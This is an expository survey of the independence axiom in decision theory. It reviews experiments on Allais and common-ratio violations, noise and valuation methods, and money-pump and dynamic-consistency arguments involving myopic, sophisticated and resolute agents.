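These results are evidence against Allais's explanation, but the algebra of his test still holds, because a switch in either direction contradicts every utility function. A tester should therefore count switches in both directions and include some problems in which the agent is likely to turn down the sure outcome.

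## What violations in human experiments show

No utility function can explain why someone would choose the sure 3000 and then the 20% chance of 4000, but their preferences may still satisfy independence. They may have made a mistake in one of the choices, since people often answer the same question differently when asked twice. The pattern might also come from the numbers the experimenter chose or the way the questions were presented. Researchers still disagree about how much of the human evidence comes from each.

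### How noise can produce the Allais pattern

An agent whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory may still sometimes pick the wrong option. Suppose its expected utility is 0.4 higher for a sure outcome than for a gamble, and winning nothing has a utility of 0. Dividing all the winning probabilities by four also divides the expected utilities by four, so the advantage shrinks to 0.1. The agent still prefers the safer option, but only slightly.

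Suppose that its mistakes follow a logistic rule, in which the chance of picking the better option depends on that option's advantage d:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−5d)).

The 5 measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in utility, and a higher number would mean fewer mistakes. When the sure outcome has an advantage of 0.4, the agent picks it 88% of the time. When the safer option has an advantage of only 0.1, the agent picks it 62% of the time. If a mistake in one problem doesn't affect the other, the agent's pairs of choices are distributed as follows.

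| Sure outcome or gamble | Both options risky | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sure outcome | Safer option | 55% |
| Sure outcome | Riskier option (Allais pattern) | 33% |
| Gamble | Safer option (opposite pattern) | 7% |
| Gamble | Riskier option | 5% |

This agent contradicts itself in about 41% of pairs, and the Allais pattern is more than four times as common as its opposite. An experimenter who assumed that mistakes are equally common in both directions would wrongly conclude that the agent has a special preference for certainty.

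According to *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026), Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that noise could have this effect. Noise can also produce the opposite pattern. In one of the paper's examples, an agent assigns $10 a utility of 8 and $30 a utility of 12. Its valuation of each option includes a random error of up to one unit either way. The agent never takes a sure $10 over a 90% chance of $30, because the gap between the expected utilities, 8 and 10.8, is larger than the errors can close. When both probabilities are cut to a quarter, the expected utilities are 2 and 2.7, and the agent picks the $10 option 21% of the time.

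In both examples the errors stay the same size while the utilities shrink. Echenique and Tserenjigmid doubt that this is a good model of a noisy expected utility maximiser, partly because an agent with errors of this kind sometimes picks a dominated option. They prefer a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which the agent's utility function fluctuates but the agent always maximises expected utility under its current function. In that model, dividing the probabilities shrinks the errors as well as the safer option's advantage. The agent in the table would pick the safer option 88% of the time in both problems, and each kind of reversal would occur in about 10% of pairs. If people's choices vary in this way, a fall in the share choosing the safer option is evidence against expected utility theory.

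The first kind of noise has some support, however. Psychologists have known for over a century that people make more mistakes when two things are hard to tell apart, and Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) note in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences* that the noise argument relies on this regularity.

### Asking for valuations instead of choices

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to get around the problem by asking people to name sums of money. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, a participant would first name the sure sum that is as good as an 80% chance of 4000, then the sum m for which a 25% chance of m is as good as a 20% chance of 4000. Both answers should satisfy u(m) = 0.8u(4000), so an expected utility maximiser names the same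 sum twice, apart from errors. Someone who especially values certainty names a smaller sum in the first task, because they would accept less money in place of the gamble if the payment is sure. If errors raise an answer as often as they lower it, they shouldn't create a false preference for certainty.

The team ran this test online with 900 participants and found no systematic preference of the kind Allais described, although individuals differed a lot. They also gave the same participants ordinary paired choices and showed how noise could produce the common-ratio pattern even in people whose valuations did not show it.

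Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations are also biased. Consider an agent whose utility for money is its square root, and whose expected utility for a gamble is off by 3 units, up or down with equal probability. Without errors, it would name 2560 in both tasks. With errors, it names about 2872 or 2265 in the first task, for an average of 2569. In the second task, the agent has only a 25% chance of receiving the sum it names, so an error of 3 units in expected utility becomes an error of 12 units in the utility of that sum. It names about 3918 or 1490, for an average of 2704. The higher average in the second task makes the agent appear to value certainty, though it has no such preference.

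McGranaghan and colleagues knew about this problem with averages and used a second test, which counts only how often one valuation exceeds the other. The agent with the square-root utility would pass that test if its errors in the two tasks were independent. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if there is no restriction on how a person's errors in the two tasks are correlated, any result of the counting test is compatible with expected utility theory.

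### What 143 experiments add up to

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep paired choices and require stronger evidence. Under their "strong" test, a group or person counts as preferring an option only if they choose it more than half the time, and a violation occurs only if the preferred option changes between the two choices. The noisy agent passes because it chooses the safer option most of the time in both choices (88% and 62%). Kahneman and Tversky's subjects fail because the share choosing the 3000 option fell from 80% to 35%.

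They applied this test to 143 experimental designs, with 14,909 participants in all, from *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy and colleagues, 2023). The safer option's share of choices fell in nearly 80% of the designs. The majority choice switched from the safer to the riskier option in 41%, and in the opposite direction in 7%. Blavatskyy and colleagues themselves found the common-ratio effect in 59% of the designs, no effect in 30% and the reverse effect in 10%. A similar survey of 81 designs based on Allais's original problems found his pattern in 47% and the reverse in 20%.

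The effect is common in published experiments but far from universal, and it depends on the design. It appears more often when the experimenter divides the probabilities by a large number, when the two prizes are close together, and when the stakes are large but hypothetical. Jain and Nielsen add that about a third of the papers in the larger survey used Kahneman and Tversky's exact numbers, so these are not 143 independent tests of how people treat certainty.

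Even a change in the majority choice could come from errors if subjects have different preferences. Suppose 70% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects really preferred the 3000 option in both problems. If a third of the others chose the sure 3000 by mistake, 80% would have chosen it in total. If half of the 70% then chose wrongly between the two risky options, and nobody else did, 35% would have chosen the 25% chance of 3000. Both totals match the published figures. Errors this uneven would be strange, but a test that allows any error rate up to one half can't exclude them.

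A test this forgiving has little use, though. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choices by an agent that follows prospect theory and therefore violates independence. The forgiving test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and the strong test detected it in 9,727.

The strong test gives a different picture of McGranaghan and colleagues' own paired choices, where 10% of designs showed the common-ratio effect and 10% showed the reverse. Their prizes and probabilities covered a wider range than usual, which can make violations rarer. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested another agent that follows prospect theory on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. It reversed its choice in only 383, about 10%, and in all of these the sure sum was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. In the other combinations, one option was so much better that the agent picked it both times.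 Experimenters who pick numbers at random will therefore miss most real violations, but using only the traditional numbers will teach them little about how widespread violations are.

People's preferences between lotteries also depend on how the question is asked. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, presented the same lotteries in three ways. The most common choices followed the Allais pattern, the most common prices matched the lotteries' average payoffs, and the most common happiness ratings showed steady risk aversion. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports that much of the common-ratio effect may disappear when people rank options instead of choosing between pairs, although other violations of expected utility theory remain. If people had a fixed ranking of lotteries, their answers should reflect the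 same ranking however the question is asked.

### Repeating each question eleven times

When people answer each question only once, an unusual preference is hard to distinguish from a mistake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore had 115 students in Zurich choose one lottery from each of 18 pairs, and repeated each pair eleven times with other questions in between. They also timed every answer, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

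They inferred a preference for x over y only if a student's answers met a strict condition. Pick any time limit, such as two seconds, and count only the answers given within it. The student must have chosen x at least as often as y within that limit, and the same must hold for every other limit. In symbols, the condition is

p(x)·F(x, t) − p(y)·F(y, t) ≥ 0 for every time t,

where p(x) is the share of choices that went to x and F(x, t) is the fraction of those choices that the student made by time t. For a strict preference, the left side must also be above zero for some t.

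Alós-Ferrer and colleagues rely on a theorem that covers a broad family of noise models. If the theorem's condition holds, every model in the family that fits the student's choices and response times gives x a higher utility than y, so the researchers don't have to guess how the errors are distributed or how large they are. The condition identified the student's preference in almost 90% of cases. These preferences often reversed in the way Allais described, in common-ratio pairs (such as 16 francs for sure against an 80% chance of 21) and in common-consequence pairs.

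This is the best evidence that some violations are more than noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that earlier experiments had not established this. Their method can only give a lower bound on the number of violations, because it allows no conclusion about a student whose answers fail the condition. They also used traditional kinds of problems, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that violations become less common or reverse in other kinds of problems.

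McGranaghan and colleagues have since mapped preferences over a much wider range of prizes and probabilities. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), they report regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility theory can't explain. The debate has shifted a little from whether people systematically depart from expected utility theory to how they do so.

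### Is certainty the cause?

Even when people violate independence, a preference for certainty may not be the reason. Students in Jain and Nielsen's experiment violated the axiom more often after choosing the gamble than after choosing the sure $20, the opposite of the pattern expected from the certainty effect.

In Allais's problems, the sure million is also the only option that can't leave the person with nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?*, separated the appeal of certainty from the appeal of avoiding zero by adding more versions of the problem. Their safer lottery gave an 11% chance of $8. The riskier one gave a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of nothing. The other 89% paid the same prize in both lotteries, which took six values across the versions. The safer lottery was certain only when this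 shared prize was $8, but it ruled out getting nothing whenever the shared prize was above zero.

| Shared prize | $0 | $5 | $8 | $10 | $16 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to certainty | Riskier | Riskier | Safer | Riskier | Riskier | Riskier |
| Avoidance of zero | Riskier | Safer | Safer | Safer | Safer | Safer |

Expected utility theory requires participants to make the same choice in all six columns, and 50 of the 96 (52%) did. Another 13 (14%) showed exactly the pattern for avoiding zero, which Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues call the zero effect. Nobody showed the pattern for preferring certainty. No other pattern occurred more than three times, although 64 patterns are possible even without ties.

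A strong dislike of getting nothing is compatible with expected utility theory, which can give that outcome a very low utility. The zero effect violates independence because the dislike matters more when the person can rule out the bad outcome. Cutting the chance of getting nothing from 1% to 0% is worth more to them than cutting it from 90% to 89%. Results from follow-up sessions that replaced some of the zeros with $1 suggested that people were reacting to zero in particular and not to small payments in general.

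The experiment had only thirteen participants and no prize above $20, so it is weak support for a new explanation. Avoidance of zero also can't fully explain the violations. Jain and Nielsen ran a version of their experiment in which the worst prize was $0, and violations still went mostly in the direction opposite to the certainty effect. Still, the thirteen-person experiment shows that the standard pair of problems can confuse a preference for certainty with avoidance of zero. A tester who wants to study certainty should include some pairs in which no option can pay zero.

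In *What Drives Violations of the Independence Axiom?*, Lucia (2023) looked at a different explanation, that people violate the axiom when they don't know what they prefer. He asked 300 young Americans to make 74 choices each and rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. Seventeen of the choices were between a sure $7 and a gamble over $1, $7 and $20. Another 51 mixed the same options with a third lottery in three different proportions, which gave participants several chances to reverse each original choice. The last six included a dominated option to check attention.

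Participants kept the same preference throughout in 52% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the version. They were more consistent when they felt confident and answered quickly. This could be because people have firm preferences over some pairs of lotteries and improvise on the rest, but random error would also produce this pattern, since people feel less sure and make more mistakes when a decision is close.

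The direction of the violations is more informative. When Lucia's participants were unsure of themselves, most of their violations of independence involved choosing the gamble over the sure $7 and then choosing the safer option when both options were risky. One reading of cautious expected utility predicts the opposite, that people who can't decide between a gamble and a sure outcome take the sure outcome.

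### Lotteries with the risk removed

Lotteries are hard to evaluate, even for someone with no feelings about risk. In *Simplicity Equivalents*, Oprea (2022) tested how much of people's odd behaviour comes from this difficulty alone. He turned each lottery into a "deterministic mirror", which looks much the same but pays the lottery's average value for sure. For example, the mirror of a 90% chance of $20 pays 90% of $20, which is $18. Because the mirror involves no risk, anyone who values it at a different amount has made a mistake.

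People usually value a likely gain at less than its average payoff and an unlikely gain at more, and they do the reverse with losses. Prospect theory attributes this mainly to people distorting probabilities. Oprea's subjects made the same errors with the mirrors, which involved no probabilities, and the pattern was 97% as strong as with real lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was 66% as strong, even though nobody could lose money on the mirrors used to measure it. Subjects who made large errors in one task also tended to make large errors in the other (correlation about 0.6).

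Oprea concludes that most of the pattern in lotteries is also a mistake, which people make because they use rough shortcuts instead of calculating carefully. But subjects who misunderstood the mirrors and treated them as lotteries would give the same results. Oprea tried to prevent this misunderstanding by describing the mirrors without mentioning probability, and the results barely changed with more training, a more sophisticated group of subjects or five times the pay. Confused or careless subjects would also tend to give answers closer to the middle in both tasks, which would look like overvaluing small amounts and undervaluing large ones.

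His subjects put a money value on one prospect at a time, so the experiment does not directly test independence. It bears on the axiom because distorted probabilities are one of the main explanations for Allais's results. It also fits Andreoni and Sprenger's results, in which the usual distortions appeared only when students named the sure sum they valued as much as a gamble.

### Giving people the arguments

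If a violation is just a mistake, people should want to correct it once they see the problem, as Savage did. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this with 29 people, who made a choice, read an argument against it, and then chose again. Most of them still violated the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom. However, the sample was small and the choices involved imaginary money.

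A more recent experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the procedure with 147 people and real payments. Participants who had violated the principle read Savage's argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it.

| First choices | Argument they read | Switched as the argument recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Violated the principle (60 people) | For the principle | 32 (53%) |
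| Followed the principle (87 people) | For Allais's choices | 31 (36%) |

The two movements cancelled out, so the share of the group that violated the principle stayed at about 41%. At first the violations went in both directions about equally, much as random error might produce, but afterwards 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones.

Savage's supporters can point out that his argument persuaded a larger share of its readers. But a third of the group ended up with Allais's choices after reading an argument about them, which is hard to call a slip. Some participants may have gone along with the experimenter, but that can't be the only reason, because they would then have been equally ready to accept either argument.

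Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got results more favourable to Savage in 2022 by asking people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. 83% wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and three quarters of those people then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and half left the conflict unresolved. People seem to like the principle more as an abstract rule than when they see which choices it requires in a particular case.

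### Which axioms fail in richer data

Experiments on independence usually assume that people satisfy the less controversial parts of the theory, such as transitivity and avoiding dominated options. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Ever since Allais*. In each of 50 rounds, 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in only one of three equally likely states. Prices changed each round, and the students were paid for one round chosen at random.

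Students' choices can go wrong at three levels. The most basic is contradiction. Someone who picks bundle X when Y is cheaper shouldn't pick Y at other prices when X is cheaper, and the same goes for longer loops of choices. The second level is dominance. If there are two equally likely states and the assets cost 1 and 2 per unit, buying one unit of the cheap asset and two of the expensive one costs 5. Swapping the quantities gives the same chances of the same payoffs for 4, so the first purchase wastes money whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. The third level is expected utility theory, which adds the independence axiom.

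Dembo and colleagues scored each student at each level by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the violations disappeared. A score of 1 means no violations, and a score of 0.95 means the student wasted up to about 5% of the money.

| Standard | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| No contradictions | 63% |
| Also respects dominance | 28% |
| Also satisfies expected utility theory | 16% |

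On average, the budgets had to shrink by 12.5% to make the choices consistent with some ranking that respects dominance, and by only another 2.3 percentage points to make them consistent with expected utility theory. The first reduction was larger than the second for 85% of the students, and 39% needed no second reduction.

A weak test does not fully explain the small second gap. When the researchers simulated subjects who chose at random but always respected dominance, only about 20% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility theory. Giving up transitivity, as some theories do, would not help much to explain the students' choices either. Every student whose choices formed a loop also contradicted themselves directly in at least one pair of choices, which no stable preference between two bundles can explain.

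These results are a problem for the theories that economists built in response to Allais. Most of these theories weaken independence and keep the other axioms, so they can explain only the smaller part of what the students did.

But the experiment doesn't show that people obey independence. Its three states were always equally likely, so it never gave the students a common-ratio or common-consequence pair. The order of the levels matters because a careless click by a perfect expected utility maximiser will often show up as a contradiction or a failure of dominance. A large first gap may therefore reflect a lot of noise rather than a deep rejection of the basic axioms. A tester who used only Allais-type pairs would miss these failures, since neither option in such a pair dominates the other and two choices between different lotteries can't form a loop.

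## Whether an agent that violates independence can be exploited

Experiments can show that people violate independence, but not that there is anything wrong with doing so. The main argument against violating it involves a series of choices. An agent that violates independence may prefer one of two options before it learns something and the other afterwards. Someone who controls the order of events can then charge it for switching.

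### Paying to swap and swap back

Suppose an agent prefers a sure 3000 to an 80% chance of 4000, but also prefers a 20% chance of 4000 to a 25% chance of 3000. It holds a ticket that pays 3000 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, which has a 25% chance of happening. A trader makes it two offers.

1. Before the draw, he offers to exchange the ticket for one that gives an 80% chance of 4000 if the ball is red. The new ticket amounts to a 20% chance of 4000, so the agent pays a fee of 10 for it.
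2. If the ball is red, the agent now holds an 80% chance of 4000. The trader offers a sure 3000 in its place for another 10, and the agent accepts.

| | Red ball (25%) | Any other ball (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses both offers | 3000 | 0 |
| Agent accepts both offers | 2980 | −10 |

The agent ends up with what it first held, minus one or two fees. The trader hands back exactly what he took, so he collects the fees without any risk.

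The fees can be larger than this. The u–v agent with the 10% premium for certainty values the new ticket 50 higher than the old one, so it would pay 40 for the first exchange. If the ball was red, the agent would pay another 80 for the second. On average it would lose 60. The trader can't repeat this with the same ticket, because the draw has already happened. But a trader can charge an agent with circular preferences for the same series of exchanges again and again.

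This pump is also weak because an agent that knew about the second offer could refuse the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts a pump as evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows in advance which offers are coming, since a trader who knows more than his customer can take money even from rational people.

### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument, which doesn't involve a trader. He proved that an agent must satisfy independence if, in every decision problem it might face, it carries out its plans and judges each later choice only by what can still happen.

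Suppose a ball will be drawn from an urn in which 25% of the balls are red. Only if the ball is red will the agent get to choose between a sure 3000 and an 80% chance of 4000. Before the draw, it can plan to take either one. Planning to take the 3000 gives it a 25% chance of 3000, and planning to take the gamble gives it a 20% chance of 4000.

Suppose the ball is red. This rules out the 75% chance of nothing, so the agent now chooses between a sure 3000 and an 80% chance of 4000, and it takes the 3000. If it always carries out its plans, it must have planned this choice, so before the draw it ranked a 25% chance of 3000 above a 20% chance of 4000. The same argument works with any lotteries L and M in place of the two options, any lottery N in place of nothing, and any probability above zero in place of 25%, which gives the independence axiom.

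Decision theorists call the plan-following premise dynamic consistency. An agent can satisfy it by sticking to its plans even when it would later prefer not to, or by planning only what it will later want to do. The agent can still respond to news, because a plan can specify different actions for a red ball and a black one.

The other premise is usually called consequentialism, although it has little to do with the ethical theory. It requires the agent to choose after a red ball is drawn exactly as it would if it faced the same choice without any draw.

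The proof also relies on reduction. Bradley and Stefánsson apply this assumption to plans in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, requiring the agent to value a plan exactly as it values the lottery that the plan produces. Someone who likes to get bad news early might reject this requirement, because two plans can give the same chances of the same prizes but reveal the result at different times.

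Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, gives a newer version of the theorem in terms of regret, by which he means regret about a mistake the agent could have recognised beforehand, not about bad luck. He takes his example from Savage's reaction to Allais. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the new price, $2,228.41, seems only trivially higher. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

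Hammond proves that an agent can avoid all regrets of this kind in every finite decision tree if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. To derive expected utility theory, he also has to assume continuity and some conditions on how preferences in different states are related.

Completeness needs almost no further assumption here, because Hammond assumes that there is always at least one acceptable option. Grilo (2026) acknowledges in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* that behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent that ranks two options equal from one that can't compare them.

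The phrase "every finite decision tree" also involves a strong assumption, that the agent can set out the whole tree before it starts. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) builds on Hammond's later work and considers trees that grow in ways the agent couldn't have modelled in advance.

### Three agents in the same tree

An agent with the common-ratio reversal must give up at least one of Hammond's premises, but it has some choice about which. The table shows how three agents with the same preferences would respond to the trader's two offers if they knew both in advance.

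| Agent | Before the draw | If the ball is red | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look ahead (myopic) | Pays 10 to swap | Pays 10 to swap back | 25% chance of 3000, less one or two fees |
| Predicts its own later choices (sophisticated) | Refuses | Collects 3000 | 25% chance of 3000 |
| Sticks to its plan (resolute) | Pays 10 to swap | Refuses to swap back | 20% chance of 4000, less one fee |

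Only the myopic agent loses money and gets nothing in return, because it pays for a ticket and then pays again to get rid of it.

The sophisticated agent keeps its money but gives up a plan it prefers. It would most like to pay 10 for the 20% chance of 4000 and hold on to it. But it knows that it would swap back if the ball was red, so that plan isn't available. It has to treat its own future choices as a constraint, much as it would treat somebody else's.

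The resolute agent pays only one fee, and in return it gets the plan it prefers. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The drawback is that if the ball is red, the agent has to refuse a sure 3000 in favour of an 80% chance of 4000, although it would take the 3000 if it faced the same choice without an earlier plan. It therefore satisfies dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism.

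Bradley and Stefánsson note that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication. If it does, an argument for independence needs a money pump that works on an agent with foresight.

### Charging an agent that looks ahead

Gustafsson's pump for independence does work on such an agent. This time the agent starts with the ticket it prefers, which gives an 80% chance of 4000 if the ball is red. The trader announces that if the ball is red, he will offer to exchange the gamble for a sure 3000, free of charge. If the agent pays him a fee of 10 before the draw, he will never make the offer.

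The sophisticated agent knows that it would accept the sure 3000, so unless it pays the trader to leave, it really has a 25% chance of 3000. It prefers a 20% chance of 4000, even after a small fee, so it pays. But it could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers, and it is now 10 poorer whatever the colour of the ball. The u–v agent with the 10% premium would pay almost 50.

The myopic agent does not lose any money. It sees no reason to pay the trader, and if the ball is red, it takes the free exchange. It ends up with a 25% chance of 3000, which it likes less than the ticket it started with. The resolute agent refuses both offers and keeps its ticket.

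The prediction relies on backward induction, working out the last choice first and then moving back towards the start. Some critics object that this assumes too much, because an agent that has already made an irrational choice has little reason to trust its own rationality later. *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the problem by using trees in which the choice that backward induction recommends leaves no further choices to make.

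In the urn example, suppose it were rational to refuse to pay the trader. An agent that refused would then still be rational if the ball was red, and it would take the sure 3000. Refusing would give it a 25% chance of 3000, which it likes less than paying, so refusing would not be rational. The argument doesn't require the agent to trust itself to choose rationally after a mistake.

One might also object that paying the 10 was sensible, given what the agent knew about itself. Gustafsson agrees, but he faults the agent's preferences, because they are why it couldn't count on itself to keep the ticket for free.

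Allais's original choices require a different money pump, because the urn pump depends on a preference such as the one between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. Choosing A (a sure million) over B, and D (a 10% chance of 5 million) over C, doesn't reveal that preference. Gustafsson instead adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

Suppose a coin toss will give the agent option C on heads and option B on tails, which are the two options it likes less. After the toss, the trader will offer D in exchange for C, or A in exchange for B, at a price of $20. The agent would accept in either case. But here are the chances of each prize before the coin lands:

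| Coin toss between | 5 million | 1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and B | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| D and A | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The exchanges leave the agent with the same chances as before, so it pays $20 for nothing. An agent that foresees this will pay the trader $10 beforehand to leave it alone. It still pays for a lottery it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

This argument assumes that between two lotteries with equal chances of the same prizes, the agent prefers the one with the lower fee. Almost anyone should accept this, however much they dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices as rational, accepts a stronger principle of this kind.

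### What else the pumps assume

Both pumps depend on three assumptions. The first is that an agent with a strict preference would pay at least a tiny fee to get the option it prefers. The second is that agents should choose based only on what can still happen, which resolute agents reject. The third is that preferences are irrational if they would lead to exploitation in some possible situation, even if the agent never meets a trader who could exploit it.

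The argument needs more additional axioms to exclude some violations of independence than others. In the table, the agent either prefers L to M or is indifferent between them, and then compares a mixture of L and N with a mixture of M and N, where N is a third lottery.

| Ranking of L and M | Ranking of the mixtures | Axioms needed besides those above |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers L | Prefers the mixture with M | None |
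| Prefers L | Ranks the mixtures equal | Transitivity and dominance |
| Prefers L | Can't compare the mixtures | Completeness |
| Ranks L and M equal | Prefers one of the mixtures | Transitivity, dominance and a preference for lower fees |

The second row requires an extra step. Suppose an agent prefers a sure 3000 to an 80% chance of 4000, but is indifferent between a 25% chance of 3000 and a 20% chance of 4000. If the first preference is strong enough, the agent also prefers a sure 2990 to the 80% chance of 4000. By dominance, it prefers a 25% chance of 3000 to a 25% chance of 2990, so by transitivity it also prefers the 20% chance of 4000 to the 25% chance of 2990. Its preference between the 2990 and 4000 options therefore strictly reverses when both probabilities are cut to a quarter, and the trader can use the urn pump on that pair.

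These additions are needed because the version of independence that rules out only strict reversals is too weak to yield expected utility theory, even with the other three axioms. Gustafsson defends transitivity and completeness with separate money pumps, and the pump for completeness is especially controversial. If it fails, the argument for full independence fails too, although the argument against strict reversals still holds. The agent that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues described, which appears to violate independence only because it can't compare some gambles with a sure outcome, would then not be ruled out either.

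Another objection is that money pump arguments prove too much, because agents that satisfy every axiom also seem to be exploitable. For example, an agent might face an endless series of offers, each of which gives it slightly more money than the last. It can stop at any time and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Each offer looks worth accepting, but accepting them all loses money.

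Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept every offer. If it expected to accept all the later ones, it would see that accepting the first leads to the penalty, and it would refuse. It must still pass up a sure gain, since wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later. He concludes that passing up a sure gain is not in itself a sign of irrationality, but that paying for something one could have kept is a sign of it. By this standard, the sophisticated agent did nothing wrong when it gave up its preferred plan in the first tree. Its preferences become a problem only in the second tree, where it pays the trader to leave.

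People do not seem to let traders money-pump them indefinitely. Gustafsson doesn't see this as a problem for the money-pump argument, because people who change their preferences to avoid losing money have accepted its point. This doesn't settle whether capable AI systems would also change their preferences.

### The case against sticking to a plan

Resolute agents avoid all these pumps. The argument for independence therefore depends on whether it can be reasonable to be resolute, and Gustafsson examines six accounts of how resoluteness might work. In the second tree, the resolute agent has refused to pay the trader, the ball is red, and the agent holds an 80% chance of 4000. It plans to refuse the sure 3000 that the trader now offers.

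On the simplest account, the agent prefers the 3000 and refuses it anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such behaviour on the grounds that following the plan leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the draw, but now the alternative is a sure 3000, which the agent prefers.

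Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it now wants the gamble more. Then it keeps its ticket and its money, but only by abandoning the preferences that the pump was supposed to prove irrational. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes the agent unable to accept the 3000. But the original tree doesn't contain an option to bind oneself in this way. If we add one, we can also make it expensive enough that the agent declines.

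McClennen later suggested that a resolute agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson answers that if the agent cares about steadfastness, that concern belongs in its ordinary preferences, the ones the axioms govern. We could then describe the trader's offer as "3000 after breaking my plan", which the agent might like less than a plain 3000.

This version is harder to dismiss, because the agent now prefers to stick to its plan and so no longer acts against any preference. Gustafsson objects that this preference is unreasonable. He argues that the agent's reasons for adopting the plan don't apply after the draw, and that having adopted it is not in itself a reason to refuse the money. He makes the same objection to an agent that hates being exploited. By the time it could act on this feeling, it has already lost the chance to keep everything for free, and that loss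 is a sunk cost.

In the mildest version, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to break it. Gustafsson finds little wrong with this, but it doesn't help here, because the agent prefers the sure 3000 and so would break its plan.

### Replies from defenders of violations

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Hammond's theorem shows only that satisfying independence is one way to be consistent over time. An agent can instead drop consequentialism, stick to its plans, and never lose money to a trader. The essay compares this to honouring a commitment that has become inconvenient.

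The essay originally claimed that sophisticated agents are safe from money pumps too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that they sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, and the author added a correction. Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma, in which a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them.

The author replied that an agent can avoid both if its preferences were always about whole plans. Such an agent prefers at every point to carry out the best overall plan, so it has no conflicting preference to overcome. This description is coherent, but it doesn't fully answer Gustafsson. The agent still has to treat a sure 3000 differently depending on what might have happened if the ball had been another colour, and he would ask why the agent should care about that.

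The essay argues that an agent should evaluate its total risk rather than each part separately. With a large safety net elsewhere in the lottery, it can take more risk with the rest. But a commenter noticed that people who make the Allais choices do the reverse, playing safe when the shared prize is a million and gambling when it is nothing. The essay's reasoning may justify some violations of independence, but it seems to count against the most famous one.

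The same commenter questioned whether one can consistently worry about pumps while giving up consequentialism. A pump is bad because the agent ends up with less than it could have had, by its own standards. An agent that refuses an option it would otherwise prefer, because of events that can no longer happen, also seems to end up with less than it could have had. The essay's main example is an agent that maximises the long-run growth of its wealth, and other commenters doubted that this agent violates independence.

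*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a sequel by the same author, makes the more conditional argument that the coherence of a rule for ranking lotteries depends on how the agent relates its later choices to its earlier ones and on what sorts of environment it will face. Committing to a plan protects an agent against one failure, but the agent will sometimes follow a plan that it would like to revise.

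Looking back is easier to justify when fairness is at stake. In an example from the economist Peter Diamond, someone has to give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. This preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes can't be better than either.

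Suppose she tosses the coin and Robbie wins. If she considered only what could still happen, she would face the same choice as before and would prefer to toss the coin again. Most people would say she should give the good to Robbie, because both of them have had a fair chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend some violations of independence by arguing that chances can be valuable in themselves, and that half a chance of getting a good can be worth more than half as much as getting it for sure. They conclude that such violations need not lead to inconsistent behaviour, and that arguments about dynamic consistency don't show the violations to be irrational. They accept that people with these preferences may sometimes avoid information, or care about when they find out the result.

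Gustafsson doesn't think she is irrational either. On his view, Robbie getting the good fairly and Robbie getting it unfairly are different outcomes, so she doesn't violate independence once we describe the outcomes properly. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe the case his way or give up the axiom.

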